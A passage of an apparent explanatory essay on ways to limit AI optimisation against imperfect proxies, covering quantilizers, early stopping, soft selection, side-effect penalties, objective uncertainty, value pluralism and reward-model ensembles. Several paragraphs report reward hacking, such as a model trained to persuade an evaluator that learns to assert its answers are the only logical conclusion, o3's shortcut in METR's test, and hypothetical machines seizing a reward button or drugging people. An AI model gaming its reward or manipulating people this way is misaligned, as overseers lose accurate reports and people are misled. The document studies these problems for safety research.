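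According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), Taylor showed that quantilizing is the best strategy with this kind of guarantee. To keep harm within 100 times the trusted level, whatever the harm turns out to be, an agent must not make any action more than 100 times as likely, because that action might be the only harmful one. Under this limit, the agent gets the highest expected score by making the top-scoring actions as likely as the limit allows, as a quantilizer does.

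Best-of-n selection has a similar guarantee, because drawing n samples makes any action at most n times as likely to appear. But a quantilizer with the same limit picks higher-ranked actions on average. With q = 0.01, its action outranks 99.5% of the trusted distribution on average, compared with 99.0% for the winner of best-of-100 selection. A discussion of *Explained Simply*, an essay about quantilizers, suggests building a quantilizer today by sampling from a language model that people think is safe and choosing at random among the best-scoring samples.

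The bound fails if effects the proxy misses can be good as well as bad. Suppose half of the trusted actions have an unmeasured benefit of 100 and half have an unmeasured harm of 100, so the average is zero. If the proxy ranks all the harmful ones higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always does 100 units of harm. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that only pure imitation has any guarantee if unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction. If the harms are limited but the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or maximising the proxy.

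Carey also tested quantilizers that learned from recordings of people playing three simple games. In all three, they did better than an agent that maximised the proxy. In one game, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. A quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in that game. Quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two, including pinball, the only game where the theoretical guarantee applied. Limited data may explain the pinball result, since the top 1% of the 380 recordings is about four.

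The table shows the trade-off if proxy scores follow a bell curve and the trusted distribution has a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe.

| q | Average proxy score, in standard deviations above the trusted average | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

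Each tenfold cut in q adds less to the score than the one before, but multiplies the possible risk by ten. Demski and Garrabrant compare the risk level to a knob that seems to improve performance as someone turns it up, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Competition would push developers to turn it up, because customers would notice a better score every day, while a one-in-1,000 risk could easily stay hidden through hundreds of uses.

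### Repeated choices and the trusted distribution

Taylor's bound applies to a single choice. A system that makes 10,000 independent choices, each with a one-in-10,000 risk, has a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe, compared with 1% for the trusted distribution.

The guarantee weakens much more when harm comes from a combination of choices. Suppose a catastrophe requires five particular steps, and a trusted person would take each one 1% of the time. That person would take all five about once in ten billion attempts. If each step is in the top 1% by proxy score, a system that quantilizes separately at every step with q = 0.01 will take all five every time.

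Quantilizing over whole plans restores the bound, so the risk in this example is at most one in 100 million, but it gives up much of the benefit. If a plan's score is the sum of five independent steps with equal spread, a plan from the top 1% scores about 6 single-step standard deviations above average, compared with about 13 for a plan built by choosing from the top 1% at every step.

*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to decisions with many steps and gives a reasonably fast way to compute the result. It generalises earlier work that assumed the costs of separate steps are independent, an assumption that fails in the five-step example. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) also studies quantilizing agents, but doesn't settle when an agent could set its own threshold as it learns.

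The guarantee also depends on how good the trusted distribution is. Human behaviour is a natural choice for tasks that people already do well, but not for tasks that almost nobody achieves. If one in a trillion human research plans would cure a cancer, q has to be around one in a trillion to pick such a plan reliably. The guarantee then limits risk only to about a trillion times that of the trusted distribution, which is no limit if the original risk was one in a million.

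A distribution that treats all outcomes alike can be dangerous too. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) covers quantilizers, among other decision rules, but assumes that they start from a uniform distribution. Its results are a good reason to avoid that starting point, but they provide little evidence about a quantilizer that starts from careful human behaviour.

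Demski and Garrabrant add that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI's summary suggests that a quantilizer would rarely hand its decisions to a maximiser if doing so were very unusual under the trusted distribution. This is plausible if the distribution describes ordinary office work, but less so if it describes the work of AI engineers, who routinely build optimisers.

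### Satisficing

A satisficer looks for a plan whose expected proxy score reaches some threshold. This definition doesn't rule out extreme plans. A system told to make at least a million dollars on the stock market could invest carefully, or it could cause a crash and profit from it. Both plans meet the target, so the system's choice depends on which one its search finds first.

A satisficer could also meet its target by building a maximiser, which may be easier than working out a detailed plan. A quantilizer is a satisficer that guards against this by also taking into account how unusual an action is. Without that safeguard, even a low target can lead to extreme behaviour if the system must be nearly certain of reaching it, as in the widget factory.

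*Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* explores agents that have no utility function at all. Without one, a system has no number to push to an extreme, but designers still need a way to tell safe plans from dangerous ones.

A satisficer gives up whatever it could have achieved above its threshold. This matters little when people need only a fixed amount, such as enough heat for a house. In a competitive market, "good enough" tends to mean at least as good as a rival's product, so developers would keep raising the threshold.

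### Stopping early

A system's score on its proxy rises gradually during training, so developers can stop before the system starts doing worse on the real goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain when to stop.

A policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible points form a solid with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction. If the proxy and the goal are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction increases both rewards at first. Once the path reaches a side of the solid, it has to turn and follow that side, and the new direction may reduce the goal reward.

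For example, suppose someone is walking east across a room. The proxy is how far east they get, and the goal is how far they get in the direction 40 degrees north of east. Each step of length 1 adds 0.77 to the goal. The walker then reaches a slanted wall, and can get further east only by following it 60 degrees south of east. Each step still adds 0.5 to the proxy but now takes 0.17 from the goal.

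The walker can avoid this without knowing exactly where the goal lies, as long as it knows that the angle between proxy and goal is at most θ. If the path makes an angle φ with the proxy, some possible goal gets worse when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ is less than sin θ. The walker should therefore stop when a step raises the proxy by less than sin θ times as much as the first step did. When θ is 40 degrees, the cutoff is 0.64 times the first step's gain, so the walker stops at the wall.

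Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on many small simulated tasks with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. With the rule, this never happened, but the reward was between 10% and 44% lower on average, depending on the task. In the room, if the goal had been 40 degrees south of east, each step along the wall would have added 0.94 to the walker's progress toward it. The rule would still stop the walker, because the true goal could be any goal within the limit.

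This drawback makes the rule hard for competing developers to keep following. In roughly four out of five of these experiments, a developer who kept training would have seen no fall in the true reward. The rule also needs a correct θ, and if the real angle is larger than the one used, the result can be as bad as with no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from expert judgements of the true reward, and think the method is most useful where avoiding a fall is essential.

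### Choosing less sharply among candidates

Developers can also use soft best-of-n, which gives every candidate some chance of being chosen, with a higher chance for higher scores, so that a single overrated candidate is less likely to be selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that finds the best setting from a sample of candidates with both proxy and true scores. In one test on a small language model, the researchers made the proxy wrong for the top 5% of responses. With about 50 or more candidates, well-tuned soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n.

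HedgeTune looks for the point where more optimisation stops helping, and relies on a theorem that there is at most one turning point. The theorem is too broad as stated, because in the earlier example where one candidate in 1,000 has an error of +100, the expected goal value rises, falls and rises again. Capping the goal values to meet the theorem's conditions doesn't change this. The result holds for best-of-n if the average goal value rises and then falls only once as the proxy score increases. Otherwise, HedgeTune could choose the lowest point instead of the highest.

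*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested softer selection on a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model proposed several movements, and a verifier simulated each one and scored it for progress and safety. The researchers added errors to the verifier, for example by making the simulated arm respond too strongly.

Across all 60 tasks, going from 1 candidate to 75 still raised the average share of runs that finished the task safely, from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for a perfect verifier. But in some tasks near people, going from 30 candidates to 75 lowered that share from 82% to 70%. Rejecting every movement that the verifier classified as unsafe did not solve the problem, because with position errors, the number of unsafe movements that passed this filter rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

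The next table compares the best soft setting with ordinary selection, using 75 candidates.

| Verifier error | Safe completion, ordinary | Safe completion, soft | Violations, ordinary | Violations, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

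These gains are encouraging but uncertain. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so chance could explain a difference of about 4 points. No single setting was best for every kind of error, and the researchers picked the best of several for each kind.

If the gains are real, competition would not necessarily push developers to abandon this method. Once optimisation has passed the point where it helps, reducing it improves both safety and performance, so developers have a selfish reason to do it. But they have to measure the true result to know this. A developer who sees only the verifier's scores will think that softer selection makes the robot worse.

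Encouraging variety during training has worked less well. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on simple grid games where the visible reward differed from a hidden safety score. Training widened the gap between the two, and entropy regularisation, a bonus for keeping choices varied, did not fix it. The models settled on a rewarding strategy before they found the safer one, and such a bonus can't preserve good behaviour that a model has never tried. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that reducing optimisation pressure doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and recommends combining limits on how far a system can drift with changes to the reward itself.

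### Penalties for side effects

Another method lets the system optimise as hard as it can, but subtracts a penalty for changing the world:

proxy score − μ × (amount of change)

Here μ sets the strength of the penalty. In the budget example, the penalty could apply to each unit that any of the four goods moves from its starting level of 10.

| μ | Each counted good | Each omitted good | True value |
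|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.011 | 45.5 | 4.5 | 10.66 |
| 0.02 | 40 | 10 | 11.98 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 10 | 10.60 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 9.21 |

Taking a unit from an omitted good changes two goods, so it incurs twice the penalty of using a unit of the unspent budget. A penalty between 0.0125 and 0.025 stops the system from taking anything from the omitted goods but still lets it spend the whole budget. At 0.1, the system does nothing. Halving the penalty from 0.02 to 0.01 turns a nearly ideal result into a ruinous one. The right range depends on how large the proxy's rewards are, and a large enough gain will outweigh any fixed penalty.

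Real designs also need a definition of change. If change is measured against how things were at the start, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing anything. If it is measured against what would have happened without the system's action, a system that cures a patient has a reason to undo the cure afterwards. Attainable utility preservation instead penalises actions that change how well the agent could achieve a range of other goals. This discourages the agent from gathering power, and nobody has to list what it must leave alone. However, the penalty can also apply to harmless gains in ability, and the result depends on which other goals the designers choose.

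Current models don't reliably avoid side effects on their own. Çağatan and Zhao included a puzzle in which the hidden score falls if the player pushes a box somewhere it can't easily be moved back from. The four models they tested, including GPT-5-mini, lost 6.4 to 9.5 points to this, out of a maximum of about 45. The prompts didn't mention the objective or any safety rule, so the models may not have realised that the box mattered. The results show a need for a penalty on side effects, but not that one would work, because the test didn't try one.

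A strong penalty makes a system least useful for large tasks, such as building a railway, because these require large changes. Customers who want such tasks done would favour developers who weaken the penalty.

### Uncertainty about the objective

Russell proposes making the system unsure what its objective is. In *Human-Compatible AI*, Gardels quotes his suggestion that machines learn to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating these predictions as "highly uncertain and incomplete". In what Russell and others call an assistance game, a person and a machine both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but the machine doesn't know what they are. It has to learn them from what the person says and does, so it has a reason to ask questions and accept correction.

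Suppose a machine assigns a plan a 90% chance of being worth 10 to a person and a 10% chance of being worth −50. Acting immediately is worth 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the machine asks first and the person knows whether the plan is good, the person will stop it when it is bad, so asking is worth 9 on average. The machine therefore does better by letting the person stop the plan, even without a separate rule requiring it to.

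Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and others proposed in 2017, applies this to a stated reward. The system assumes that designers chose the reward because it led to good behaviour in the situations they had in mind. Suppose a delivery robot's designers tested it only on roads and rewarded short routes. The reward is good evidence of what they want on roads, but not of whether they would mind the robot crossing a flower bed. A cautious robot would consider the objectives they might have meant and avoid the flower bed, since crossing it would be a serious loss under some of those objectives.

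The main objection is that the machine may become more certain of a wrong answer. In the example above, asking is worth 50 times the probability that the plan is bad. If the delay from asking loses 0.1 in value, the machine stops asking once that probability falls below 0.2%. Stopping is sensible if the machine has learned the person's preferences correctly, but if its method of learning is flawed, more evidence can make it confidently wrong, as in Arbital's case of a system that concludes people want heroin and then discounts their protests.

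Designers could also make the machine doubt its method of learning. This helps if the correct method, or something close enough, is among those it considers, but designers would have to include it without knowing which one it is. They could instead require the machine to get permission for any irreversible act, however confident it is, but the protection would then come from a side constraint rather than from the machine's uncertainty.

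Demski and Garrabrant point out that a machine could also change the preferences it is supposed to learn. For example, it could make people easy to satisfy by giving them a drug that makes them want only more of the drug. A related problem is that a machine built to maximise the reading from a reward button has an incentive to seize the button. Having the machine judge plans by its current estimate of what people want can help, because it should then rate seizing the button poorly. The estimate must still count manipulation as bad.

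A machine that predicts people's preferences correctly must also act on those predictions, which o3 did not do when it took its shortcut in METR's test.

An agent that asks a person whenever it is unsure causes little delay if its questions are quick and rare. The delays can be longer when it works alone for hours, because each question can leave it waiting for someone to answer. Developers competing to sell such agents have a reason to make them ask less often, and users may welcome this until an agent confidently does something they would have stopped.

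## Giving one agent several values

Most ways of limiting optimisation leave the contents of the objective unchanged. A designer could also add values to the objective, so that an agent that pushed one too far would do worse on the others. People seem to work like this. They want food, rest, company and many other things, and few would give up all the rest for any one. A paperclip maximiser's only goal is to make paperclips. The comparison suggests that an agent with many values might be safer than an agent with one, but it doesn't prove it.

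Agüera y Arcas goes further in his Antikythera chapter, arguing that no living thing maximises a single value and that intelligence doesn't consist in doing so.

### Tents and loops

Agüera y Arcas pictures an ant's well-being as the height of a tent. Each point beneath the tent is a state the ant could be in, such as how warm or how well fed it is. The tent meets the ground where the ant would die, for example by starving, freezing or drying out. Every uphill path therefore eventually leads down again. Eating is good for a hungry ant, but an ant that never stopped eating would die. Near the top, the slope can be gentle, and evolution leaves the ant free to wander there.

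His other argument is that people's preferences sometimes run in a loop, which a single score can't represent. An agent that always raises one number can't return to its starting point, just as an ant that only walks uphill can't. In a 1969 example from the psychologist Amos Tversky, a man means to buy the simplest model of a car for $2,089. Power steering would bring the price to $2,167, which seems a small difference, so he adds it. By the same reasoning he adds a $47 radio and $64 power brakes, and carries on until the car costs $2,593. He then decides that the extras aren't worth $504 and that he would prefer the simplest model. No set of scores fits these preferences, because each car would have to score higher than the one before, and the first would have to score higher than the last.

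Tversky found similar loops in experiments where people chose between gambles, which is good evidence that people don't always rank their options consistently. Agüera y Arcas extends the conclusion to ants, bacteria and corporations, but the argument is weaker there. A delivery driver paid for each round can earn as much as possible and still return to the depot every evening, because each round adds to the driver's total pay. Similarly, an ant that leaves its nest hungry and comes back full hasn't returned to the same state.

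Agüera y Arcas accepts that the tent changes shape as the ant uses up energy, but objects that the explanation is circular if the tent always changes so that the ant is walking uphill. This is a fair objection to a tent invented after watching the ant, but not to a rule, fixed in advance, for how hunger changes the value of food, because the ant's behaviour could prove that rule wrong.

Loops in preference can also lose an agent money. The car buyer would rather have the simplest model and $504 than the car with all the extras, so he would probably accept $500 to hand the extras back. A dealer could then sell them to him again and make $4 each time. This gives developers a reason to remove such loops from an agent that handles money.

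### One number for many values

Having many values doesn't prevent an agent from being a maximiser. In 1947, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about agents that choose between gambles. It has four conditions:

- *Completeness*: of any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
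- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- *Independence*: mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences meet all four, it is possible to give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The theorem sets no limit on how many things the agent cares about. Suppose an ant's utility is

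−(f − 10)² − (t − 25)²

where f is the food in its body and t is its temperature. This is a tent with its peak at 10 units of food and 25 degrees. An ant with this utility function keeps two quantities within bounds, and it does so by maximising one number.

Agüera y Arcas points out that food is good only until an animal is full, and that an animal couldn't survive by subtracting one brain signal from another and acting on the result. This rules out some simple ways of adding values up, but not a function in which the value of food depends on how much the animal has already eaten. As evidence that pain doesn't add up, he cites patients whose colonoscopy ended with an extra stretch of milder discomfort and who later remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant. This contradicts simply adding up the discomfort minute by minute, but a utility function can assign a value to the experience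 as a whole.

The theorem doesn't show that any real agent meets its four conditions, and Tversky's subjects did not. It can also become trivial, because almost any behaviour maximises something if an observer is free to choose what. Agüera y Arcas notes that someone could describe a long-lived company as maximising the number of people it employs, the time it wastes or the complaints it receives.

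He has shown that living things can act intelligently without maximising one measurable quantity. The theorem shows that a consistent agent with fifty values is still a maximiser. We can't conclude much about safety from either result, because safety depends on how the values combine. An agent that trades fifty values at fixed rates would still give up forty-nine of them for a large enough amount of the other.

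The theorem excludes the most extreme paperclip agent, the absolute agent, which prefers any chance of one more paperclip, however small, to everything else it cares about. This agent violates the continuity condition, which requires that some gamble between one paperclip and nothing be exactly as good to it as a world rich in its other values but without the paperclip.

### Wrong weights and missing values

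Suppose people care about two values, A and B, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the two share a budget of 100 units. If a designer tells an agent to maximise the weighted sum 0.6a + 0.4b, where a and b are the units given to each value, every unit the agent moves from B to A adds 0.2 to the score. The agent therefore gives all 100 units to A, as if A were its only value. It would do the same with weights of 0.51 and 0.49, and a small error that put B ahead would make it give the whole budget to B.

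The designer could use logarithms instead, so that each value has diminishing returns:

0.6 × ln a + 0.4 × ln b

The agent now stops moving units when one more unit would add the same amount to either term, which happens at 60 units of A and 40 of B. If this formula also gives the true value, this split is worth 3.932, the most the budget allows.

The last column of the table shows the loss from getting the weights wrong as a share of the budget. For example, a loss of 2% means that a perfect division of 98 units would have been just as good.

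| Weights the designer used | Units of A and B | True value | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60 and 40 | 3.932 | none |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 70 and 30 | 3.910 | 2% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 90 and 10 | 3.621 | 27% |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 99 and 1 | 2.757 | 69% |
| 1 and 0 | 100 and 0 | falls without limit | everything |

The loss in true value equals the KL divergence between a coin weighted 60–40 and one weighted by the designer's mistaken figures. This loss grows slowly at first as the error increases, so moderate errors do little harm. Diminishing returns are less attractive if people's values add up in a simple sum. The 60–40 split would then be worth 52, while giving everything to A would be worth 60. A designer who isn't sure whether values add up this way might still accept the loss of 8 as insurance.

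If the designer leaves a third value, C, off the list, the agent leaves nothing for it. As in the earlier example with four goods, the agent always gains a little by taking the resources that C uses. Diminishing returns guard against wrong weights but not against omitted values, although even a small weight for C would protect some of it.

A tent would protect C somewhat better than logarithms do. If the agent wanted exactly 40 units of A and 30 of B, it would have no use for the remaining 30 units. But C would survive only because the two ideal amounts happened to add up to less than the budget. In an uncertain world, the agent might also use the spare units to make sure it hit its targets, as in the widget factory example.

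In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), Rentschler and Roberts train a language model to answer questions while another model, the evaluator, estimates the probability that each answer meets certain criteria, such as being correct. The reward is a weighted sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. With two criteria of equal weight, an answer with a 72% chance of meeting each one beats an answer that is certain to meet one and has a 50% chance of meeting the other. A plain average would reverse that order. Rentschler and Roberts report that training a model for both accuracy and brevity this way gave them control over both.

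### Whether one reward is enough

Reinforcement learning researchers have had their own version of this dispute. In *Reward is enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton proposed that maximising a scalar reward, a single number at each step, is enough to produce the abilities that make up intelligence. They wrote that this number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk, and they regarded learning with several separate rewards as a solution for special cases.

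Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) that a single number can't account for everything intelligent agents do, and that relying on one makes unsafe behaviour too likely. They want systems to receive a separate reward for each objective.

Suppose an agent values both A and B and has three plans. One produces 10 units of A and none of B, another produces 10 of B and none of A, and a compromise produces 4 of each. For any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the extreme plans has a weighted sum of 5 or more, while the compromise has 4. An agent that maximises a weighted sum will therefore never choose the compromise, even if people would much prefer it. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) compares methods that reduce several objectives to one number in this way.

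Silver and colleagues could answer that the designer should reward the logarithms, which do favour the compromise. That works for a single choice, but a reinforcement learner adds up its rewards over many steps, and the sum of the logarithms at each step isn't the logarithm of the total. Suppose an agent can produce 10 units of A and 0.1 of B one day and the reverse the next, or 2 units of each every day. Over two days, alternating yields 10.1 units of each good, while the steady plan yields 4. With equal weights, the daily logarithms add up to 0 for alternating and 2.77 for the steady plan, so the agent picks the steady plan even though it produces less of both goods.

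The designer can fix this by giving the agent a running total and rewarding changes in its logarithm. A single number is therefore more flexible than the example with three plans suggests, but the designer must know in advance which combination people want. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) examines more generally which goals each way of writing an objective can express.

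Multi-objective methods let people postpone the decision about how to weigh values against each other. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) contrasts two approaches. A self-driving car usually combines safety, comfort, progress and energy use in one weighted score, and engineers adjust the weights in test scenarios. They don't claim that these weights are a defensible ethical judgement about risk. The alternative is to calculate the Pareto front, the set of options where improving one objective means giving up some of another.

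Wang's example of a Pareto front comes from a study of how to share out donated livers. Sharing them across a wider area helps the sickest patients wherever they live, but the organs spend longer in transit. Bertsimas and colleagues simulated hundreds of rules and recorded the deaths, regional inequality and transport distance under each. They discarded any rule that was worse than another in every respect and left the choice among the rest to policymakers.

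This makes trade-offs visible, and people can change their priorities without training a new system. But it doesn't protect a value that nobody measured. In the budget example, every split of A and B on the Pareto front uses all 100 units, so C gets nothing whichever split people choose. Separate rewards don't guarantee balance either. The small language models that Pihlakas and Kuriakose tested had a separate reward for each aim and sometimes still pursued one without limit.

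### Several estimates of one goal

Developers also train several reward models for the same goal and combine their scores. They can use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for differences between the scores. This reward-model ensemble might stop an agent from exploiting the mistakes of a single model, but it doesn't give the agent more values.

Two papers from 2023 set the pattern for later results. Coste and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein and colleagues found the same, but some reward hacking remained because all the models in an ensemble shared certain faults. Their ensembles worked better when the models differed before the final stage of training.

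Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain the limit with a standard formula. If J judges make errors with the same variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the error of their average score has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

The first term shrinks as the number of judges grows, but the second approaches ρσ². Dividing σ² by this variance gives the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance as the panel's.

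| Correlation between errors | 4 judges are worth | 100 judges are worth | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 100 | none |
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Afrin and Shihab measured real judges and found that a panel of four was equivalent to about 1.5 independent judges. By the formula, the correlation between judges is then about 0.56, and adding more judges of the same sort could never make the panel equivalent to more than 1.8 independent ones.

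Harder optimisation can easily cancel a gain of that size. If the errors follow a bell curve and v is the variance of the averaged error, the top score among K candidates exceeds that candidate's true quality by at most √(2v ln K) on average, not counting any error shared by every candidate. A panel equivalent to 1.5 judges lowers this limit by 18% compared with a single judge. Choosing among 181 candidates instead of 32 raises the limit back to its single-judge level.

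*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a more optimistic theorem. If a proxy is close to the true reward on average over the starting model's responses, gains from optimising the proxy carry over to the true reward. The paper uses this to calculate how quickly reward hacking falls as judges are added to an ensemble. But if the judges share an error, their average converges to the true reward plus that error, however many are added.

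Comparing the judges' scores can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose four judges all rate a long answer 2 points above a short one. They would give the same scores whether the long answer really is 2 points better or the two are equally good and every judge overrates length by 2 points. Disagreement reveals only the errors that judges don't share, so they could all agree and still be wrong. An extreme case of a shared error is a value that every judge ignores.

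Rentschler and Roberts saw this happen in training. They rewarded a model for convincing an evaluator that its answers to school mathematics problems were correct, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising while accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its answer and assert that no other conclusion was logical. They then averaged the judgements of four evaluators, the model itself and one model from each of three other developers. The reward became smoother, but accuracy still collapsed, because the model found empty phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

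Giving the evaluator the true answers worked much better. Accuracy stayed stable when the evaluator had them for 10% of the questions and fell only slightly at 1%. This fits the argument about shared errors, since the true answers came from outside the panel. Outside checks are harder to find where there is no answer key. Afrin and Shihab kept two judges from different model families out of their panels to serve as checks, then compared the judges' rankings. The rankings had a correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended questions, where the two judges tended to contradict each other.

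Ensembles are still worth having. Afrin and Shihab tried every combination of five judges on answers from a very small language model. All five together overstated the quality of the chosen answer less than single judges did, and they picked slightly better answers. More elaborate ways of combining the scores did not clearly beat the plain average. Even so, the average of all five picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test questions, although about 37% of the questions had one among their 32 candidates.

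The need to save compute pushes developers towards ensembles whose members have much in common. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes several ways to save it, such as giving one model several small output layers or averaging the parameters of several reward models into one. Members that share most of a model probably share more of its mistakes, which would fit Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that differences introduced early in training help most.

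### Handing hard choices back to people

All these methods assume that each pair of options has a right order, even if nobody knows what it is. But the philosopher Ruth Chang thinks two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par" and a choice between them a hard choice. Deciding whether to become a doctor or an architect might be one.

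Philosophers test whether two options are exactly equal by slightly improving one of them. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. If the options were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would decide the choice. But a slightly better chance of helping the war effort would probably leave the student as torn as before. If so, his preferences break the completeness condition, and von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't apply to him.

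In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes that AI systems learn to recognise hard choices and hand them to people. She thinks a coin flip is the wrong way to settle a hard choice because it takes no account of the different ways the options matter. Wang agrees about choices like the student's, but thinks a coin flip is fine for choosing between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona.

Chang thinks people should decide by making a commitment. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, she explains that someone who commits to becoming a philosopher thereby gains a reason to be one instead of a lawyer. On this view, neither the person nor a system working alone would have a better option to discover, and the system couldn't make the commitment on the person's behalf.

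Existing systems can't easily detect when a choice is hard. A system with one weighted score always ranks one option higher or scores them equally. Choices between options on a Pareto front can be hard, but they can also be very easy. In Wang's example, preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake could both be on the front, because each offers something the other lacks. Records of what people chose don't help much, because someone who picked an option may have preferred it, tossed a coin, or thought hard and committed to it. A reward model trained on such records would treat all three as preferences.

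Wang suggests a different use for an ensemble. Each member has the same values but weights them slightly differently, using weights that people would consider reasonable. When every member prefers the same option, the system chooses it, and when they disagree, the system treats the choice as hard.

Suppose the members' weights for A range from 0.5 to 0.7, with the rest on B. Option X offers 8 units of A and 4 of B, and option Y offers 5 of A and 8 of B. A member with a weight of 0.5 prefers Y, by 6.5 to 6. A member with a weight of 0.7 prefers X, by 6.8 to 5.9. Adding 0.1 units of A to X changes neither preference, so the choice counts as hard under the small-improvement test. X would need more than 1 extra unit of A before all the members preferred it.

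The example also shows why an agent shouldn't pick at random. It could swap X for Y, and then Y for a version of X with only 7.9 units of A, because the members disagree about both swaps. The agent would end up with less of A and no more of B, and someone could repeat the swaps, as the dealer did with the car buyer. If a person had committed to X at the start, the agent would have had a reason to refuse to swap.

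The method doesn't limit what the agent will sacrifice when the members agree. If a plan offered a million units of A in exchange for all of B, every member would approve it, and the agent would never ask. Members with diminishing returns would disagree more often about such plans. The agent would still overlook a value missing from every member's list, and would treat a choice that people find agonising as an easy one.

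Wang presents the method as an untested concept and expects it to be slow and expensive. A self-driving car can't hand a decision about risk to its passenger mid-turn, and a trading system that stopped to ask would lose its purpose. Chang told Cherwell that her own solution would also be expensive, but she considers it necessary for alignment.

She leads a project to build it. Oxford's Faculty of Law describes the project in *The Parity Model* as a one-year effort with simplified models. One application is recruitment, where the system would compare candidates by the employer's criteria and refer hard choices to the hiring committee. The committee would decide what matters most in each case, and its answers would also shape how the system treats later candidates. Recruitment suits the proposal because a committee can usually take a day to decide.

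Two committees choosing among the same candidates could reasonably commit to different values, one to experience and the other to promise. A system that learned a single set of weights from both would not represent either committee's commitment.

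## Keeping many values among people and AI systems

The two hiring committees could each keep their own system, and a candidate rejected by one could still apply to the other. On a larger scale, people could leave values spread among many people, institutions and AI systems, instead of trying to fit them all into a single objective.

There are four separate arguments for a world like this. Each has its own premises, so one can fail without the others.

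| Argument | Premises |
|---|---|
| Different errors | Value-holders make different mistakes, so someone notices each serious one, and the others listen or have to stop |
| Divided power | Nobody can overpower everyone else, and those with other aims defend their share of the world's resources |
| Room for revision | Some present values are mistaken, people can find this out later, and change will still be possible when they do |
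| What people are owed | Other people's wishes count in themselves, and everyone has a sphere that others may not take over, even to improve the result |

Someone could accept the argument from what people are owed and still believe that a wise dictator would make the world happier, because the argument isn't a prediction of better outcomes.

### Whether value-holders make different mistakes

Suppose ten reviewers check a plan, and each has an even chance of missing a serious flaw. If their errors are independent, all ten miss it about once in 1,000 times. But if one flaw in five is a kind that none of them can see, at least 20% of flaws get through, however many reviewers there are. Ensembles of reward models have the same limit, because they can't catch errors that all the models share. How well people and AI systems with many values can catch each other's errors therefore depends on how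 alike they are, and AI may be making them more alike.

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested how similar language models' answers are when a request has no single right answer. They collected 26,070 such requests from real conversations with a chatbot and picked 100 to study. They had more than 70 models answer each request 50 times, with settings that allowed plenty of randomness. Another model turned every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which can be treated as a direction in space. The researchers measured the similarity of two answers by the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for identical directions and near 0 for unrelated ones.

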